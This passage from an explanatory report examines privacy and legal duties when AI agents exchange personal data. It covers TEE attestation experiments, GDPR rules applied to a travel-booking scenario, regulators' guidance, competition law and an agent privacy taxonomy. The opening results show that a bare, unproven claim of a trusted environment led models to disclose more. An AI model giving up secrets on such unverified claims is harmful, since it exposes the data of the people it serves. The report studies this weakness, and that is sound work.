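| There is no TEE | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| There is a TEE, with no proof | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| There is a TEE, and attestation passed | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| There is a TEE, but attestation failed | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

All ten models disclosed less when attestation failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more than they had after an unsupported claim about a trusted execution environment (TEE), and three disclosed less. On average, the claim raised disclosure far more than adding proof did, so a dishonest counterpart might get models to disclose more just by making the claim.

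The experiment used no real TEE, and a cautious answer doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the evidence. Still, an ordinary program should check the attestation and withhold the secret from the agent until the check succeeds. This would stop false claims from working, but it wouldn't make an overcautious agent disclose enough to get a deal.

Two earlier trials also had disappointing results. Bottazzi and Park built a prototype matching app that would reveal private profiles only to compatible users, but the profiles varied too much to score reliably. They then let language models negotiate secretly in the board game Diplomacy, promising that nothing would leak unless the models reached an agreement. The models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than in the ordinary game.

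### The no_retention flag in Baur Software's PAP

The Principal Agent Protocol (PAP), which is separate from Meta and Sierra's Personal Agent Protocol, uses its `no_retention` flag to enforce deletion of individual pieces of data. If the traveller's assistant sets the flag on her insulin doses, an agent that can't present a TEE attestation never receives them.

The documentation leaves some doubt about what the flag guarantees. In Baur Software's *Frequently Asked Questions*, some answers make the TEE compulsory and others call it optional. According to one answer, the flag makes the recipient discard its copy of the receipt. A receipt lists types of data, such as "medical condition", but not their values, so discarding it wouldn't delete the insulin doses. It would still help, because the entry "medical condition" alone reveals that she has one. Proof that the agent ran in a TEE also doesn't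 guarantee deletion unless the assistant compares the measurement with that of a program that someone has checked to make sure it deletes the data.

PAP is at an early stage. Baur Software's *Principal Agent Protocol* describes version 0.1.0, which is open source and has development kits in six languages. Its 34 ready-made health and finance agents use only public data and ask for no personal information, so they don't test the flag.

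## European law applied to two agents that exchange data

A sealed program that deletes the traveller's health notes protects her only if the insurer chooses to run it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, binds the insurer and the travel company whether or not they use such a program. It applies to organisations that handle information about identifiable people, even when their software chooses what to ask. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The United Kingdom kept a very similar law after leaving the EU.

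Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the Lisbon booking, the travel company is a controller, so it is responsible for what its agent collects and stores.

### Questions before and after the sale

Article 5 binds the company to purpose limitation and data minimisation, and Article 6 requires it to have one of six lawful bases. The obvious basis for a booking is contract, which covers data necessary to perform a contract with the traveller or to take steps she requested beforehand. A price quote is such a step, so the company may ask for her dates to prepare one, but not yet for her passport number.

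Courts read "necessary" narrowly. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets, made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". In January 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU held that this wasn't necessary for a rail contract, since the company could greet customers without using a title. A travel company would likewise struggle to show that it needs to know whether a customer's trip is for work.

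The company could try to rely on legitimate interests instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, sets out the test in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that purpose, and the person's own interests must not take precedence. A question about flexible dates might pass if the answer leads straight to a cheaper fare. Combining several answers to estimate her budget ceiling probably fails the last condition, because few customers expect a fare enquiry to raise their own price. The company could offer an optional budget filter and, with her consent, use the figure only for that filter.

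The GDPR doesn't directly stop the company's agent from asking for a diagnosis, because it regulates processing, which includes collecting data, and a question that gets no answer collects almost nothing. The EU wallet rules, by contrast, limit the request itself. Article 25 of the GDPR narrows this gap by requiring controllers to design systems that process only necessary data by default. An agent that starts every conversation with a medical questionnaire is hard to reconcile with that requirement, even if most assistants decline to answer.

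### The allergy and the diagnosis

Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and none of them covers processing just because a contract requires it. Even if the kitchen has to know about the nut allergy, the company will normally need the traveller's explicit consent. Its agent should ask whether she needs a special meal, say who will receive the answer and store only the allergy. Asking for her diabetes diagnosis would breach data minimisation even with her consent, because the company only needs to know that she wants a fridge.

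It is unclear whether an assistant can give this consent for the traveller. The GDPR defines consent as an indication of the person's own wishes, and the Court of Justice held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. Sharing her allergy because she told the assistant to "book everything" closely resembles relying on a pre-ticked box. If she approved sharing the allergy with this recipient, the assistant only passes on her consent, and a signed mandate could prove that she gave it. The ICO says explicit consent is hard to rely on unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the service also works without the data. The traveller has that choice if she can book the same trip with an ordinary meal.

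Inferences are harder to classify. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even if the medicines need no prescription. A request for a fridge reveals less, since the fridge might be for baby milk. But a company that uses the requests for the fridge, the low-sugar meals and the needles to infer that she has diabetes is processing health data. It is less certain whether the company is doing so if it only stores the three requests in the same file. The ICO wants organisations to assess in advance whether an agent could make such inferences. If it could, they need a valid exception and must tell people that it might, or they can restrict the agent's ability to infer. The travel company could restrict it by sending each request to the hotel or airline and keeping no combined profile.

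### How long the company may keep each fact

Storage limitation, also in Article 5, lets a controller keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR gives no number of days. Applied to the trip, the rules give roughly this result:

| Data | When the company's agent may request it | How long the company may keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel dates | With the price enquiry | Until the quote lapses, or with the booking record if she buys |
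| Budget ceiling | Only as an optional filter | Until the search ends |
| Passport number | Once she has chosen a flight that requires it | Until the trip is over, unless another law requires longer |
| Nut allergy | When she orders meals, with explicit consent | Until the last meal, or until she withdraws consent |
| Diabetes diagnosis | Not for this trip | It should delete the diagnosis if it receives it |
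| Calendar | Free dates only | As for travel dates |

Other laws can lengthen or shorten these periods. Tax law requires companies to keep invoices for years, though invoices don't have to include passport numbers. Customers have at least two years to bring claims over a package holiday, so the company can justify keeping the booking record that long. If the traveller complains that the kitchen served her nuts, the company can also keep the allergy record to defend itself. By contrast, a 2004 directive on flights into the EU required airlines to delete, within 24 hours of arrival, the passenger data they collected for border checks.

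These differences make an agent's conversation history awkward to store. One A2A task may contain the dates, the passport number and the allergy, each with its own retention period. If the company kept the whole transcript for two years because of possible claims, it would hold the passport number too long, so it has to delete individual facts from the transcript.

The table also covers facts the company never asked for. If the traveller's assistant attaches her whole health file, storing it counts as processing, and the company has no lawful basis for that even though its agent didn't cause the leak. Any company that deals with assistants therefore needs a routine for discarding data it should not have received.

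### Informing a person through her assistant

Article 13 requires the company to tell the traveller who it is, why it wants the data, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and what rights she has. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) confirm that this information is due when the company obtains the data. With agents, that could be the first message containing her travel dates, and a notice attached to the ticket comes too late.

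The assistant will receive the notice, and the GDPR doesn't settle whether informing the assistant counts as informing her. Article 12 requires the information to be intelligible and easily accessible to the person. A company that sends a clear notice has a good argument that it has met this requirement, but she learns nothing if her assistant discards the notice. An assistant that shows her every notice in full would repeat the problem with privacy policies, which few people read. It would do better to compare the notice with her preferences and interrupt her only when the two conflict, as P3P browsers did.

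Article 12 of the GDPR lets controllers combine their notices with standardised icons, which must be machine-readable when displayed electronically, and authorises the Commission to define them. Icons for "shares with partners" or "keeps for two years" would suit an Agent Card well.

### The user, the provider and the travel company

Besides the controller, the GDPR recognises processors, which handle data for a controller and on its instructions, and joint controllers, which together decide the purposes and means of processing. The traveller is none of these when she books her own holiday, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. If her employer used the same assistant to book staff travel, the employer would be a controller and the assistant's provider would usually be its processor.

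The provider's role in the traveller's private booking is disputed, but it is probably a controller for some of the processing. In guidelines from 2021, the EDPB treats whoever decides which data to process, and for how long, as a controller. The traveller chose the trip, but the provider decided what her assistant remembers and largely how it judges what to share. The provider can argue that it only carries out her instructions, as a processor would. However, a processor normally acts for a controller, and she is exempt. Under the GDPR's preamble, her exemption does not extend to firms that supply the means for personal activities. The provider is certainly a controller if it uses her conversations to train its models for its own purposes.

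The travel company and the airline are an easier case because the same guidelines include a nearly identical example. A travel agency that sends customers' data to an airline and a hotel chain to book a package is a separate controller from each of them. They become joint controllers if they set up a shared booking platform and agree on which data to store and who may see it. Connecting two agents through A2A therefore doesn't by itself make the companies joint controllers, but giving the agents a shared memory might.

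In 2019, the Court of Justice held that an online shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its pages was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. If an assistant's provider built a travel company's booking service into its product and both profited, a court could treat the transmission of a user's data between them the same way. The user could then exercise her rights against either company.

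Regulators have not settled these questions. Controllership was the subject of the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* in 2024, and the ICO put it first in its January 2026 list of new risks from agents. In February 2026, the Spanish regulator, AEPD, published a guide to agentic AI. According to Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, the AEPD calls for a specific analysis of roles when an agent uses third-party services or is itself provided by another company, and expects the controller to design and document the data flows.

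### Passing the data to a third agent

When the travel company's agent sends the fridge request to the hotel's agent, the hotel becomes a controller with its own duties. It needs a lawful basis, and it must inform the traveller about its use of her data within a month, or when it first contacts her if that is sooner, unless she already has the information. The travel company must already have told her that its recipients include the hotel, or hotels as a category. If she later asks who received her data, the company must identify the recipients where it can. The Court of Justice decided this in January 2023 in a case against the Austrian postal service, which had told a customer only the categories of recipient. The traveller can therefore learn afterwards some of what A2A's opaque execution hides during the booking.

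If she has the record of her allergy erased, the company must also notify each recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Its agent therefore needs a record of which facts it sent to whom.

The rules differ if the third agent belongs to a processor, such as a translation service. A processor may not bring in another processor without the controller's written authorisation. The authorisation can be general, but the processor must then tell the controller about changes so that it can object. This procedure suits suppliers that change every few months, but an agent that picks a translation agent from a directory in the middle of a conversation leaves the controller no time to object. The controller would therefore have to approve a closed list of processors in advance.

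### Regulators' statements on agents

Regulators broadly agree that using agents doesn't reduce anyone's duties. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that when the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents on 8 October 2026, its representative Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, concludes that a company can't transfer its responsibility by letting an agent run a campaign. It also tells organisations to obtain evidence about their suppliers' data sources, purposes and controls instead of relying on labels or contractual assurances alone. By that standard, neither a P3P policy nor a signed MyTerms agreement would be enough evidence on its own.

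The ICO's call for evidence is not binding, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. In May, the ICO (2026) also promised dedicated guidance on agents.

The ICO's 30 requests for evidence, reported in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026), show where it lacks answers. The ICO asks what developers should tell the firms that use their agents so that those firms can work out who is controller and who is processor. It also asks for real examples of how organisations decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. Another request concerns tamper-evident logs of each agent's actions. Such logs could conflict with storage limitation, because nobody could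 delete a passport number from a log that cannot be altered. Recording the type of each fact without its value would avoid most of the problem.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU authority for many large technology companies. Its *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026) says that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, but have now committed not to. It also discusses people who write to someone with such an agent, probably without knowing about it. The traveller's friends are in this position if her assistant reads their messages to plan the week. But the statement is mainly about training, so it gives no rule on what her assistant may tell the travel company.

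The EDPB's recent texts address agents only indirectly. Its consultation draft of guidelines on web scraping leaves the roles of different organisations to case-by-case analysis. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised to issue joint guidelines with the Commission in 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law interact.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would leave data minimisation and storage limitation as they are, but four of its changes would affect the trip.

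The first would change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could. A guest enquiry under a pairwise identifier might then fall outside the GDPR for the travel company while remaining personal data for the assistant's provider. The travel company could keep the enquiry without a time limit until a later booking gave it her name. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 to drop this change.

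Another change would relax a business's duty to inform a person when their relationship is clear and limited, the business's activity is not data-intensive, and the person probably already knows who the business is and why it wants the data. The exemption would not apply to a business that passes the data to other recipients, so it would suit a craftsman more than the travel company.

The proposal would also add an exception to the ban on processing health data. The exception would cover sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. If the controller found such data, it would have to remove them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The exception might cover a diagnosis accidentally stored in an agent's memory, but it would not entitle the agent to ask for one.

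The Commission's most useful proposal for agents would require many websites and apps to accept machine-readable signals that give or refuse consent. An assistant could then refuse marketing on the traveller's behalf, and the company would have to accept the refusal, whereas it could ignore a browser's P3P preferences. The existing duties continue until Parliament and the member states adopt a final text.

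### Secrets between competing companies

Some disclosures are illegal even though they involve no personal data. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct between companies that restrict competition. Exchanging plans for future prices is one of the clearest examples. In July 2024 the Court of Justice considered a group of banks in Portugal that had told each other about future changes to their loan margins. It held that such an exchange can break the law by its nature, so a competition authority does not have to prove that customers paid more.

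Suppose a hotel in Lisbon is overbooked and its agent asks a rival hotel's agent to take ten guests tonight. The agents may settle the number of rooms and the price for those guests, because the deal requires it. If the rival's agent adds that its hotel's rates will rise to €160 in July, it discloses something the deal doesn't require. A privacy filter would let the sentence through because it names no one. The competition rule against such disclosures resembles data minimisation, but it protects the hotels' customers, who take no part in the conversation, so the hotels' consent can't make the exchange lawful.

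The rule also covers exchanges through a common partner. A hotel may quote its rates to the travel company, which needs them to sell rooms, but the company's agent should not forward one hotel's planned rates to another hotel. The traveller's assistant may normally tell one company what a rival has offered the traveller, as any buyer can. A provider would face greater legal risk if its assistants collected planned prices from hundreds of companies and relayed them.

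The closest precedent is a 2016 Court of Justice judgment on E-TURAS, a Lithuanian travel booking system. The system's operator sent a message to the travel agencies using it, announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, and then built the cap into the software. The Court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it to the authorities or rebutted the presumption with other evidence, such as proof that they consistently gave larger discounts. Proof that the operator had sent the message was not enough by itself to show that an agency knew about it.

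The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the company's direction, which suggests that a company "knows" of a message even if only its software has read it. An agent that receives a rival's future prices should therefore stop the exchange, keep the prices out of its company's pricing system and alert a person who can object on the company's behalf. Deleting the message would destroy evidence that the company had refused to take part.

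### The MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons, the engineering consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, is developing tests that could let companies check how a counterpart's agent treats data instead of relying on the counterpart's assurances. On 1 October 2026 it published the first draft of its Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 15-page paper that sorts the ways an agent can mishandle personal information into 25 numbered "vectors" in five domains and provides a six-stage method for tracing an incident from trigger to harm. The draft builds on the legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy and on risk frameworks from NIST, the American standards institute.

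The taxonomy covers what an agent collects, keeps, passes on and does, whereas earlier work on language models concentrated on what the models had memorised. MLCommons warns that, through chains of tools and secondary data channels, agents "can compromise privacy even when their direct responses are secure", as AgentLeak's results also showed. Rijo's article refers to leaks "via handshakes", which suggests that it covers contacts between agents.

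The six-stage method may be more useful than the list because it accounts for harm, which most leakage rates do not measure. In the trip example, the trigger might be a routine question about needles in hand luggage, and the harm might be a higher insurance premium the following year. Tracing the steps between them would show which of the assistant, the travel company's memory or the insurer's agent would be the best place to intervene.

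The draft is open for comment, and MLCommons aims to use it to develop benchmarks in 2027 that score how well each assistant protects data. A separate plan from MLCommons (2025) ranks the reliability of agents in stages. A system first has to show that it can do its task, then that it stays within the task, and only then that it protects confidential data. This order makes sense for a buyer, because an agent can avoid leaking data by doing nothing. But a benchmark can't show what a company does with a passport number after the exchange, so it would complement an audit rather than replace it.

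### Duties that fit in a field

Elshout (2026), in a thesis at Delft University of Technology on privacy threats in MCP and A2A, observes that the two protocols' privacy properties have received much less attention than their security. Several of the legal duties could become fields in either protocol without much difficulty:

| Duty | What a field could hold | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
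| Purpose limitation | A purpose for each requested fact | Whether a later use is compatible with it |
| Data minimisation | Which facts are required, and in how much detail | Whether the task really needs them |
| Storage limitation | A deletion date, or an event such as the return flight | Whether the period is justified, and whether a dispute extends it |
| Lawful basis | The basis, with a reference to any signed consent | Whether the consent was free and informed, or whose interests prevail |
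| Health data | A label on facts about health | Whether harmless facts reveal a condition together |
| Duty to inform | The controller, the recipients and a link to the notice | Whether the traveller has understood it |
| Onward sharing | Named recipients and a standard deletion request | Whether each recipient is a controller or a processor |
| Competition law | No field for future prices in messages between rivals | Whether the companies compete, and whether a fact is sensitive |

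As with P3P, a company can fill in every field and still break the law, but the false or excessive entry would be on record before the assistant sent anything. The deletion request is probably the best place to start because it requires no agreement on what counts as necessary. The traveller already has a right to ask, and the company's agent can confirm receipt in the same format. A person may still have to decide whether an exception lets the company keep the data.
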